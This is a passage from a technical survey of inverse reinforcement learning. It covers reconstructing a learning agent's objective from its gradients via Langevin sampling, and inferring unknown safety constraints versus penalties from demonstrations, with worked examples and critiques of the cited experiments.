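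*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that need not follow a gradient. It assumes only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed behaviour tends to zero, or that it converges to an optimal softmax policy. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

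### Sampling from the learner's objective

Krishnamurthy and Yin do without features. Let $F(\theta)$ be whatever the learner maximises, for instance $J-\lambda(B-b)^2$. Their observer reconstructs $F$ as a function of the policy parameters, in five steps:

1. Many learners start from random parameters and follow noisy gradients of $F$.
2. The observer divides each change in a learner's parameters by a step size, which gives a noisy gradient $g_k$ at the learner's position $\theta_k$.
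3. The observer keeps a point $\alpha_k$ of its own and moves it along $g_k$, by a large amount if $\theta_k$ is close to $\alpha_k$ and by almost nothing if it is far away.
4. The observer adds random noise to $\alpha_k$.
5. After many repetitions, the logarithm of the density of the points $\alpha_k$ gives $F$, up to a scale and a constant.

The last step relies on a property of *Langevin dynamics*, a random walk that drifts uphill. Suppose first that the observer could obtain the gradient at $\alpha_k$ itself. With a single parameter, the walk is

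$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\frac{h\kappa}{2}\,F'(\alpha_k)+\sqrt h\,w_k,$$

where $h$ is a small step size, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the drift and $w_k$ is standard normal noise. Let $\rho$ be the density of the points. The drift carries points uphill at a rate of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}F'\rho$, and the noise spreads them from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of $\tfrac12\rho'$. The two flows balance when $\rho'=\kappa F'\rho$, and therefore

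$$\rho(\alpha)\propto\exp\bigl(\kappa F(\alpha)\bigr).$$

If $\kappa=1$ and points lie twice as densely around one policy as around another, $F$ is $\ln2\approx0.69$ higher at the first. An observer who doesn't know the learners' step size knows $\kappa$ only up to a factor, so they can recover $F$ only up to scale.

In reality the learners decide where the gradients come from. Krishnamurthy notes that an observer facing an adversary cannot tell it where to evaluate them. The observer therefore weights each gradient by a *kernel* $K_\sigma$, a bell-shaped function of width $\sigma$ and total area one. The simplest version is

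$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\frac{h\kappa}{2}\,\frac{K_\sigma(\theta_k-\alpha_k)}{p_0(\alpha_k)}\,g_k+\sqrt h\,w_k,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the learners' starting points. Averaged over those points, the weighted gradient is

$$\frac{1}{p_0(\alpha)}\int K_\sigma(\theta-\alpha)\,\nabla F(\theta)\,p_0(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

which tends to $\nabla F(\alpha)$ as the kernel narrows. Without the division by $p_0$, the objective would look steeper wherever learners start more often. Krishnamurthy and Yin's main version avoids the division by scaling both drift and noise with $p_0$, plus a correction that preserves the final density. A third version averages a batch of gradients with weights that add up to one, and the observer then doesn't need to know $p_0$.

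The averaging argument treats the learners' positions as draws from $p_0$. That is accurate if each learner takes a limited number of small steps before a new one starts. The method therefore depends more on many random starts than on following one agent to the end of its training. In the first numerical example, the text describes 100 steps per learner, but the published code draws a new starting point at every step.

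That example had two parameters and an objective with two peaks. The observer used $10^7$ positions from $10^5$ learners. For each parameter, Krishnamurthy and Yin compared the distribution of the observer's samples with that of a sampler free to choose its gradients. The distances were 0.012 and 0.020, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A second example had 124 parameters, from a classifier trained on a benchmark dataset. The single-gradient method was impractical because learners almost never came close to the observer's point. Averaging 100 gradients per step gave results close to those of the unrestricted sampler, but using the gradients without a kernel gave very poor results.

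Because the step size $h$ stays constant, the observer can also track an objective that changes. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse rewards that jump at random times, including rewards that change as fast as the observer learns.

### A constrained agent with two states

The third example is a CMDP with two states, two actions and one cost, whose long-run average must not exceed $b=1$:

| State | Action | Probability that state 1 comes next | Reward | Cost |
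|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

The example averages over time instead of discounting, so the occupancy measure is the long-run share of time. The problem is small enough to solve by hand, which gives a check on what the observer should find.

Let $x$ be the probability of action 2 in state 1, and $y$ the probability of action 1 in state 2. The agent leaves state 1 with probability $0.2+0.2x$ and state 2 with probability $0.1+0.2y$. In the long run it makes both moves equally often, so its share of time in state 1 is

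$$m=\frac{1+2y}{3+2x+2y}.$$

Without the limit, the best policy is $x=y=1$. The agent takes the reward of 100 whenever it is in state 1, and in state 2 takes the action that returns it to state 1 sooner. This gives $J=60$, but the cost is $B\approx1.27$, which is over the limit.

Under the limit the agent keeps $x=1$ and lowers $y$. For $x=1$,

$$J=\frac{108+312y}{5+2y},\qquad B=\frac{4.3+4.6y}{5+2y}.$$

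Setting $B=1$ gives $y=7/26\approx0.27$ and $J\approx34.7$. The derivatives of $J$ and $B$ with respect to $y$ are $1344/(5+2y)^2$ and $14.4/(5+2y)^2$, so the shadow price is $\xi=1344/14.4\approx93.3$. At this value of $\xi$, the two actions in state 2 are equally good, while taking action 1 once in state 1 would lose about 24. The policy is therefore optimal and randomises in only one state, as expected from the general theory.

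Krishnamurthy and Yin's learners maximise $J-\lambda(B-1)^2$ with $\lambda=10^5$. They stop where $2\lambda(B-1)=\xi$, which means that they overshoot the limit by only 0.0005.

An observer who adds noise to action probabilities could push them below 0 or above 1. Krishnamurthy and Yin therefore use what they call spherical coordinates, writing each probability as the squared sine or cosine of an angle, so that every angle gives a valid policy. In their experiment, the observer averaged 50 gradients per step with a kernel of width 0.1 and ran for $10^5$ steps, but the published code runs for 150,000 steps and discards the first half. The code also calculates the gradients from the exact objective at random policies, so no agent learns.

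The samples trace a C-shaped curve of policies near the active constraint, and Krishnamurthy and Yin conclude from the plots that this matches the penalised objective. They give no measure of error. By hand, the curve $B=1$ is

$$y=\frac{8-x}{4+22x},$$

which runs from $(0.17,1)$ to the optimum at $(1,0.27)$. Along it $J$ rises from 23.4 to 34.7. With $\kappa=1$, as in the code, the density at the optimum should be about $e^{11.3}$, or 80,000, times that at the other end.

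I doubt that the samples show this, because the kernel is so wide. Averaging gradients over nearby policies gives the gradient of an averaged objective, which differs greatly from the true one when the penalty is this stiff. At $(0.30,0.73)$ on the curve, $J$ is 26.4 and the average penalty over nearby policies is about 125. At $(0.75,0.35)$, $J$ is 32.7 and the average penalty is about 157. From the first point to the second, the true objective rises by about 6 but the averaged one falls by about 25, so the samples would favour the worse policy even with unlimited gradients.

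A kernel a tenth as wide would reduce the difference between the two penalties to about 0.3, but it would need about a hundred times as many random policies per step. Even at the current width, an average of fewer than three of the 50 policies lie within two widths of the observer's point. The experiment supports the claim that the method can locate the limit, but it is not good evidence that the method can rank the policies along it.

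Converting angles back to probabilities causes a smaller problem. Krishnamurthy and Yin treat the resulting policies as samples with density proportional to $\exp F$, but the conversion crowds them towards 0 and 1. If $F$ were constant, 20% of the samples would have $x$ above 0.9 instead of 10%. The observer can correct for this by estimating the density over the angles.

### How long the observer must watch

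Krishnamurthy and Yin's theorem describes the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bound the error after $k$ steps of size $h$. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the correct distribution. Up to constants, it is at most

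$$kh\sqrt h+e^{-kh}.$$

The first term is the error from taking steps of finite size, which builds up over the run. The second is the remaining effect of the starting position, which fades as the walk continues. The observer has to make $kh$ large enough to make the second term small, and then make $h$ small enough to control the first.

The full theorem expresses this through one accuracy parameter $\delta$, to which the error is proportional apart from a logarithmic factor:

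| Accuracy $\delta$ | Largest step $h$ | Steps needed, in multiples of $\kappa C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0019 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000047 | 980,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000000021 | 330 million |

The constant $C$ depends on the objective, and the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. That many steps yield only one independent sample, and the observer needs many samples, each from a separate run, to estimate the density. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the observer can then make the error in the reconstructed objective as small as desired over a bounded region.

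The theorem also requires that the learners' gradients not become too small. The bound grows without limit as the smallest permitted gradient approaches zero, so agents close to their optimum, which suit the methods in the last section, are the least useful here. Snow and Krishnamurthy have each learner restart when its gradient falls below a threshold. They point out that training spread over many computers fits this setup, since an observer can treat the separate runs as restarts.

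The condition on starting points is much harder to meet, because their distribution must shrink as the required accuracy increases. For $\delta=0.01$, it must be at most about a hundred-millionth as wide as a fixed base distribution. The observer does not control where learners start, and in Krishnamurthy and Yin's first example the starting points had a standard deviation of 1. The theorem shows that a finite number of steps can suffice, but it does not cover that simulation.

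### Replacing the kernel

A kernel wastes most of the data, because only learners that pass close to the observer's chosen point contribute. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) estimates the gradient at that point from learners that never pass through it.

A normal random variable $X$ illustrates the idea. To estimate its density at 1, an observer could count the draws between 0.995 and 1.005, but only about one draw in 400 lands there. Integration by parts offers another way. The density at $\alpha$ equals the average of $X$ over all draws, with draws below $\alpha$ counted as zero. For $\alpha=1$, 16% of the draws now contribute. The same step gives the value of any smooth function $f$ at $\alpha$ as a ratio of two ordinary averages:

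$$f(\alpha)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1\{X>\alpha\}\,(X f(X)-f'(X))\bigr]}{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbf 1\{X>\alpha\}\,X\bigr]} .$$

*Malliavin calculus* extends integration by parts from single random variables to whole random paths. Krishnamurthy and Snow use it to derive a ratio of this kind, in which $f$ is the gradient of the learner's objective and $X$ is the learner's position at a fixed time. They replace the factor $X$ with a weight calculated from the learner's path. The observer then uses the estimated gradients in the Langevin walk as before.

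The error in each average shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ with the number of paths $N$, so halving it takes four times as many paths. For a standard kernel estimate of a smooth function of ten parameters, the usual rate is $N^{-1/7}$, so halving the error takes 128 times as many.

In return, the observer needs richer data, namely the first and second derivatives of the objective along every path. The learners must also add noise of a known size to their updates and restart at random. Krishnamurthy and Snow derive the formulas for one parameter and refer to other work for more than one.

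They tested the method on learners minimising $x^4/4+x^2/2$. With 5,000 paths, the estimated gradient followed the true one between $-1$ and 1, with a slight bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. They ran the walk for 2,000 steps and discarded the first 300. It reproduced the function closely despite occasional outliers in the gradients. A simpler method would also have worked here, because the observer sees exact derivatives wherever the paths go and, with one parameter, could join them up and integrate them.

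The paper does not test a stiff constraint, which would be harder. The path weight contains the exponential of the objective's curvature integrated over the observation time. In the paper's test, the curvature was between 1 and 4. In the two-state CMDP with $\lambda=10^5$, the curvature in $y$ at the optimum is about 44,000. Over the test's observation time of 0.8, the exponential would be around $e^{35{,}000}$, too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. A much shorter observation time or a different weight might avoid this.

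### From an objective to a reward

Even a perfect reconstruction of $F$ gives a score for each policy, not a reward for each action. The score depends on the transition law, so it stops applying if the environment changes. Snow and Krishnamurthy state that an observer who knows the transition law and the regulariser can recover the reward for each action from the objective, up to a constant factor.

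That claim is too strong, because potential shaping changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. In the two-state example, give state 2 a potential of 10 and state 1 a potential of 0. Without discounting, the rewards of 1, 100, 30 and 2 become 3, 104, 27 and 1. For $x=y=1$, the agent spends $3/7$ of its time in state 1, and the new rewards again give

$$J=\tfrac37\times104+\tfrac47\times27=60 .$$

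The two sets of rewards also give the same $J$ for every other policy, so an observer who knew $J$ for every policy could not tell them apart.

If the observer can reconstruct $F$ accurately only along the boundary, a constrained learner reveals even less about the reward. On the boundary, $F$ equals $J$, which is linear in the occupancy measure. In the two-state example, the occupancy measures on the boundary form a line segment, so the observer learns one slope. The reward has four entries, so three degrees of freedom remain: a constant added to every reward, the potential of state 2, and any multiple of the cost.

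## Telling a reward from an unknown constraint

In the earlier sections, the observer mostly knew which actions were constrained or penalised, even if the threshold or the shadow price was uncertain. Often nobody has written this down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen and, without being told, avoids breaking the plates. Someone watching sees only the friend's behaviour and has to work out which parts come from a goal and which from a rule.

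Most work on *constraint inference* assumes that the observer knows the reward. This section covers that case first because an observer who knows the reward but still can't find the constraint is unlikely to find both when neither is known.

### Adding one ban at a time

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for inferring hard constraints, which are bans on particular states, actions or features. The observer starts from a *nominal model*, a decision process that includes the reward but not the bans. For example, a nominal model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 km/h.

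The agent is noisy in the maximum-entropy sense. If transitions are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. A set of bans $C$ removes every trajectory that breaks it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If all $N$ demonstrations obey $C$, their probability is

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\mid C)=\frac{\prod_i e^{R(\tau_i)/\beta}}{Z(C)^N},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ permitted by }C}e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

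The numerator does not depend on $C$, so the most likely bans are those that make $Z(C)$ smallest. These bans rule out as much as possible of what the agent would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything it did.

Suppose a delivery robot with $\beta=1$ can take Market Street, River Road or the canal path, for total rewards of 3, 2 and 1. An observer sees three trips, all on River Road.

| Bans | Market Street | River Road | Canal path | Probability of three trips on River Road |
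|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Market Street | 0 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| Market Street and canal path | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm builds up the bans in four steps:

1. Start from the nominal model with no bans.
2. For each state, action and feature that appears in no demonstration, compute the share of trajectories that would include it at least once under the current bans.
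3. Ban the one with the largest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a further ban would improve the fit by less than a set amount.

Finding the best set of $i$ bans is computationally hard, but Scobee and Sastry prove that this greedy choice removes at least $1-\bigl(\tfrac{i-1}{i}\bigr)^i$ of the probability that the best set would remove. That fraction is 75% for two bans and never less than about 63%.

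Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the KL divergence between the observed trajectories and the model's predictions. The likelihood would be awkward to use for stopping, because it shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The KL divergence depends only on the proportions of the different trajectories, so three trips give the same result as three thousand in the same proportions. In the example, banning Market Street lowers the divergence by 1.09, and banning the canal path lowers it by another 0.31. Their algorithm stops when the next ban would lower the divergence by less than 0.1, so it would ban both after three trips, although a robot that was free to use the canal path would avoid it three times in a row 39% of the time.

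In a simulated 9 by 9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom right-hand corner would rarely make that move anyway. No method could do much better from the same demonstrations, since a rule that the agent has no reason to break barely affects its behaviour. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the fit was close but many of the inferred bans were false.

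Scobee and Sastry also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward by maximum-entropy IRL from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm could ban only squares. It found the obstacle in the middle but did not mark all of it, because the first few bans already made the obstacle's remaining squares unlikely to be visited. It also banned three clear squares. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have marked more of the obstacle but could have banned more clear squares.

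The method needs every demonstration to obey the rule. If even one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, the algorithm could never have banned that square.

Later work replaces the list of bans with a neural network. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to estimate whether each state-action pair is permitted. They alternate between training an agent under the current constraint and adjusting the network to permit more of what the expert does and less of what the agent does. A simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables learned this way to stay out of a forbidden region. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, extend the approach to limits on expected cost. They raise the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within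 the threshold. In four simple environments, the mean squared error of the recovered cost was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. An idealised version of the procedure provably converges to the expert's policy, but the version they ran has no such guarantee.

### Forbidding everything else

In the table above, the likelihood rises with every ban. In general, a ban that the demonstrations do not violate cannot raise $Z(C)$, so it cannot lower the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore warn that if the observer may ban any set of state-action pairs, the most likely constraint forbids everything the expert did not do.

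An entropy term makes the problem worse for methods that compare an agent with the expert. Kim and colleagues explain that an agent with this term visits every reachable state with some probability, so forbidding a state the expert never visited always brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's. The resulting constraint reproduces the expert's behaviour but is of little use for a new task, because it forbids what the expert had no reason to do as well as what was unsafe.

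The usual remedy is to prefer small constraints. Scobee and Sastry do this by stopping early, and Anwar and colleagues by adding a term that pushes their network towards permitting everything. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an expert who detours around the middle of a grid. Forbidden regions at the top and bottom would also be consistent with the path, but only the one in the middle explains the detour, and a preference for small constraints selects that explanation. Like the preference for small rewards in ordinary IRL, however, this preference is the observer's assumption, and the behaviour does not rule out that the regions at the top and bottom are forbidden too.

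### Better paths that the expert declined

If an expert takes a detour when a path with more reward was available, something on that path was probably forbidden. Scobee and Sastry attribute this argument to Chou, Berenson and Ozay, who used it in 2018 to narrow down where a constraint must lie. Their observer samples paths that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations. Each of these paths must contain at least one forbidden place that no demonstration visits.

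Suppose a robot goes round a pair of adjacent squares, X and Y, although the direct path through both would have been better. The observer knows that at least one is forbidden, but not which. If the robot passes through Y on another trip, the forbidden square must be X. The observer learns nothing about which squares are forbidden from an untaken path that was worse than the one taken, because the robot would have avoided it even if it were allowed.

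When the expert is noisy, declining a better path is stronger evidence of a constraint if that path was much better. An expert with $\beta=1$ choosing between two permitted paths declines the better one 27% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, but only 0.7% of the time if its reward is higher by 5.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply the argument without anyone having to try the declined paths. They fit a model of the system's dynamics to the demonstrations, then use it to generate variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward. They train a neural network to treat these variations as forbidden.

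The network must also satisfy the optimality conditions from the section on policy gradients. Wherever the expert could have gained reward by moving in some direction, a constraint must have prevented it. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and agents trained with those constraints were safer. It used only safe demonstrations, while the main earlier method also needed data from policies that might break the constraint.

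The generated paths are only as accurate as the model and the assumed reward. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot arm could have taken a shortcut, the observer will mistake a physical limit for a rule. The same mistake occurs when the expert avoids something out of dislike and the assumed reward leaves that dislike out.

An observer who can ask for demonstrations can decide where to look. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, represent the unknown boundary by a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that also measures the uncertainty at each point. The data are the points where demonstrations touch the boundary, together with the boundary's direction there, which follows from the optimality conditions. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

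1. Draw several plausible boundaries from the distribution.
2. On each one, find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that the best path between them should press against the boundary at that point.
4. Ask the expert to demonstrate the task, and update the distribution.

If the forbidden region bulges outwards at the chosen point, step 3 places the start and the goal on either side of the bulge, so a straight line between them would cut through it. The expert has to go round, so its path traces the part of the boundary that the observer knows least about. In simulations with a vehicle and a quadcopter, and in tests with a real seven-jointed robot arm, this method located the boundary more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

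### Several tasks under one constraint

Demonstrations of different tasks provide similar variety without requiring an observer to ask questions. Kim and colleagues assume that the experts have different known rewards but obey the same constraint. They look for a single cost function that separates the experts from agents that earn more reward. A state that one expert avoids only because it is out of the way may lie on another expert's route, which shows that it is permitted.

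One experiment tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1, and the learner did not know where the walls were. There were ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the whole maze. After one round of training, the learner matched the experts' reward and cost on all ten tasks.

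Kim and colleagues also state when the experts' policies determine the cost function exactly, apart from its scale. The observer needs as many different optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. Each must be at the cost limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. They call this condition strong. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions would need 400 such policies.

Even then the cost function is not unique, because potential shaping applies to costs as well as rewards. Shaping the costs makes no difference in the original environment if the threshold is adjusted to match, but it can matter if the transition law changes.

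An observer may not need the exact cost function. Kim and colleagues prove that observing enough tasks guarantees the observer nearly the experts' performance and safety, on average, on new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so doubling the candidates adds little.

### When the reward is unknown too

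Without a known reward, the argument from declined paths no longer works, because the observer can't tell which paths would have been better.

The rewards that fit an unregularised agent form the normal cone at its occupancy measure, and this cone grows as the set of permitted policies shrinks. The observer can assume no constraint and attribute all of the behaviour to the reward. The observer can also assume a constraint that forbids everything except what the agent did, in which case the cone contains every reward because the agent had no choice. If nothing limits the constraints that the observer may consider, the behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

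Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer a useful constraint from agents with different unknown rewards. Their method, CoCoRL, relies only on every demonstration being safe, without explaining why any agent behaved as it did.

As in any CMDP, a mixture of policies that each satisfy a limit also satisfies it. The *convex hull* of the demonstrated policies, which is the set of all their mixtures, therefore contains only safe policies. This holds for any costs, thresholds and rewards, even if the demonstrations are not optimal. Each flat face of the hull can serve as a cost function with its own threshold, which gives an ordinary CMDP that an agent can solve for a new reward. If the costs are known to depend only on certain features, the hull can be built from each policy's expected feature totals instead of its full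 occupancy measure.

In the original town with two routes, suppose robots may use Market Street on up to a third of their trips. One robot likes the street and uses its whole allowance, while another dislikes it and never goes there. Mixtures of their behaviour cover every share from zero to one third, which is exactly the permitted set. If the first robot had used the street on only a fifth of its trips, the hull would have stopped at a fifth, which is still safe but stricter than the real rule.

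Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe in general, because the real constraint might coincide with the hull. They also prove that, with enough demonstrations, the hull will contain the best safe policy for a new task. This second result assumes that the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so, and that old and new rewards come from the same distribution. For optimal demonstrations, the bound on the number needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has. About 1,060 demonstrations are enough for a 95% probability of losing no reward on a new task if the set has 10 corners, and about 15,200 if it has 100.

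An observer can then use the hull as the constraint when inferring each robot's reward. Since the hull lies inside the true permitted set, the normal cone at each demonstration is at least as large as the true one, so this never excludes the robot's real reward. But it may make the inference less precise. Suppose the robot that used Market Street on a fifth of its trips was indifferent between the routes. With a delivery worth 10 and a neutral River Road, an observer who knew the real limit would conclude that the robot's reward for Market Street was exactly $-0.9$, while one who took a fifth to be the limit could conclude only that it was $-0.9$ or more.

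### A constraint or a penalty

Researchers disagree about whether an observer should infer a constraint or learn a penalty as part of the reward. The case for a penalty is mainly practical, because constraint inference involves three nested optimisations, over the cost function, its multiplier and the policy. Liu and colleagues describe a simpler approach, explored by Hugessen and colleagues in 2024, which uses ordinary IRL to recover $r-\xi c$ and then trains an agent on it without any constraint. They report that this makes learning more stable but makes it harder to transfer what has been learned to other settings. In a fixed setting, the simplification need not lose anything, because a suitable regulariser makes the constrained and penalised agents behave identically.

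Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty can fail even in the original setting. Their proof uses one state with two actions, and the agent may take each action at most half the time. The only permitted policy is therefore an even mixture. Any reward that ordinary IRL infers from this policy must make the actions equally good, which is the same tie that arose when a penalty replaced a constraint in the forward problem. Always taking the first action is then also optimal, although it breaks the limit. IRL without a constraint therefore can't guarantee safety unless a regulariser such as entropy breaks the tie.

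Their second proof is harder to avoid because it concerns several tasks. With the same limits as before, one task has rewards $(1,1)$ and another has rewards $(0,1)$. The agent's policy is $(1/2,1/2)$ in both. For this policy to be optimal without the limits, the first task needs equal penalties on the two actions, while the second needs a penalty that is 1 larger on the second action than on the first. No single penalty can meet both conditions, even though the observer knows the rewards.

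Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method because it scales the learned cost separately for each task. That works here, with a cost of 1 on the second action and a multiplier of 0 for the first task and 1 for the second. But a third task with rewards $(1,0)$ would need a penalty on the first action, which no non-negative multiple of the same cost can provide. The observer would need a second cost with its own multipliers. These multipliers are shadow prices, which depend on the reward, so the tasks share the cost and its threshold but not the penalty.

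For hard constraints, Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths. The shorter path passes through one state and is worth 10, while the longer path avoids that state and is worth 9. The expert always takes the longer path. An observer may infer either that the state is forbidden or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. In a new environment where the longer path is worth only 8, an agent that learned the ban still avoids the state, but an agent that learned the penalty goes through it, because $10-1.5=8.5$ is more than 8.

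The penalty fails here partly because the observer chose a small one. The expert's behaviour shows only that the penalty exceeds 1, and a penalty of 100 would have kept the agent out of the state in both environments. Such a large penalty can replace a ban but not a limit on expected cost, because the agent would avoid all cost even though the limit allows some.

The example also assumes that the state is forbidden. If it instead carried a penalty of 1.5 for the expert, the penalty model would predict the expert's new behaviour correctly and the constraint model would not. An agent that obeyed the false ban would lose 0.5, or 6.5 if the second path fell in value to 2. An observer may reasonably accept such losses and act as if the constraint exists when breaking a real rule would be dangerous, but that danger is not evidence that the constraint exists.

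In the experiments, constraints did better than learned penalties when the task or the environment changed, although the penalties did not always fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of learning penalties by IRL, in 10 by 10 grids with limits on how often agents could visit certain cells. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe over 100 random seeds, but none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, including one that was given every demonstrator's reward.

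In a driving simulator, the IRL policies usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances from other cars. They broke these limits much more often when given a new reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was the wrong size for the new reward, as one would expect if it had included the old shadow price.

Anwar and colleagues found the opposite error. One comparison method, which added a learned penalty to the known reward, did as well as their own method on the original robots. They then transferred what each method learned to a different robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The penalty kept both robots within the constraint but was so restrictive that they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

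In the driving simulator, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car stood still before the junction by default. Kim and colleagues object that the method only replays what experts did, and so may perform very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support this objection. As long as the transition law stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as an idealised imitator that picked the best demonstrated policy, because a linear reward always has a maximum at a corner of the hull. When the transition law changed, CoCoRL remained safe but the imitator did not.

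Observing several tasks can also help to settle whether an agent has a constraint or a penalty. Take the agent with an entropy weight of 1 and a cap of $3/4$ on its second action, and compare it with an agent that pays a fixed penalty of 0.90 for that action:

| Reward gap in the task | Probability of the second action with the cap | Probability with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
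| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With a reward gap of 2, the two agents are indistinguishable. If the observer knows the rewards, a second task is enough to tell them apart. If the rewards are unknown, a single agent at 0.75 could still be of either kind, since a penalised agent with the right gap would do the same. But when many agents with different goals all stop at exactly 0.75, a fixed penalty could explain this only if their reward gaps happened to be equal. Like the bunching of incomes at a change in the tax rate, such a cluster is good evidence of where the limit lies, but it doesn't show how far past the limit each agent would otherwise have gone.

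## Extra information that fixes the reward, and its use under new conditions

Observers usually recover a reward to use it elsewhere, such as on a new map or after a limit has changed. Suppose an observer has watched an agent under one transition law and one threshold, and found the set of compatible rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises, or *transfers*, to other transition laws and thresholds if, under each of them, every reward in that set leads to the same optimal behaviour. When this holds, any reward an algorithm picks from the set predicts the agent correctly, because the true reward is also in the set.

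The behaviour of the agent with an entropy weight of 1 and a cap of $3/4$ on its second action is compatible with every reward gap from 1.10 upwards. Under a tighter cap, any of these gaps would make the agent take the second action as often as the cap allows, so the inferred reward transfers to caps below $3/4$ but not to looser ones. With no cap, the agent would take the second action 75% of the time if the gap is 1.10, 88% if it is 2, and 99% if it is 5.

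Potential shaping can change an agent's behaviour on a new map, because a change to the reward that cancels out on one map may not cancel out on another. For example, the delivery robot with $\beta=1$ and no limit earns 10 for a delivery and chooses Market Street on 69% of its trips. It would behave the same with a shaped reward of 9 on Market Street, 9 on the second block of River Road, and nothing for the delivery. If roadworks turned Market Street into a dead end where the robot had to park, the robot would enter the street on fewer than one trip in a thousand with the true reward, but still on 69% of trips with the shaped reward, because it would collect the 9 without reaching the customer.

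### Why nearby environments are enough to cause failure

Theorem 4.12 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies to agents with a strictly convex, steep regulariser such as entropy. For these agents, IRL transfers to every threshold and to every transition law in some neighbourhood of the original, however small, if and only if every compatible reward equals the true one plus a constant.

One direction is immediate, because adding a constant never changes behaviour. The proof of the other has three steps:

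1. Loosen the thresholds until no policy can reach them. The cost term then disappears, so a reward gives the right behaviour under a law $P$ only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping term for $P$.
2. This must hold for every nearby law. It is therefore enough to find two nearby laws whose shaping terms have only the constants in common.
3. Such a pair is easy to construct far from the original law. Put the states in a row. Under one law, the first action stays put and the second moves one state along, and under the other law the two actions swap roles. Then mix a small share of each law into the original. The mixtures have the required property if a certain determinant is not zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the share and is non-zero at a share of 1, so it is zero at only finitely many shares, and some arbitrarily small shares work.

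If the observer allows every reward and there is more than one state, the condition always fails, with or without a cost limit, because shaping alone leaves one free number per state. The observer therefore needs more information.

### Restricting the reward

One source of information is knowledge of what the reward can depend on. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be known features, so that every candidate reward is $Xw$ for some weights $w$. Let $U$ be the matrix that turns a function $v$ of the state into its shaping term $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$, and let $C$ have one column for each cost. Proposition 4.14 states that, with a steep and strictly convex regulariser, the observer recovers the reward exactly if

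$$\operatorname{rank}\,[X\;\;U\;\;C]=\operatorname{rank}X+\operatorname{rank}\,[U\;\;C].$$

Zero is the only reward the features can express that equals a shaping term plus a combination of the costs. Any two compatible rewards differ by such a sum. If the features can express both rewards, they can also express the difference, which must then be zero, so the two rewards are the same.

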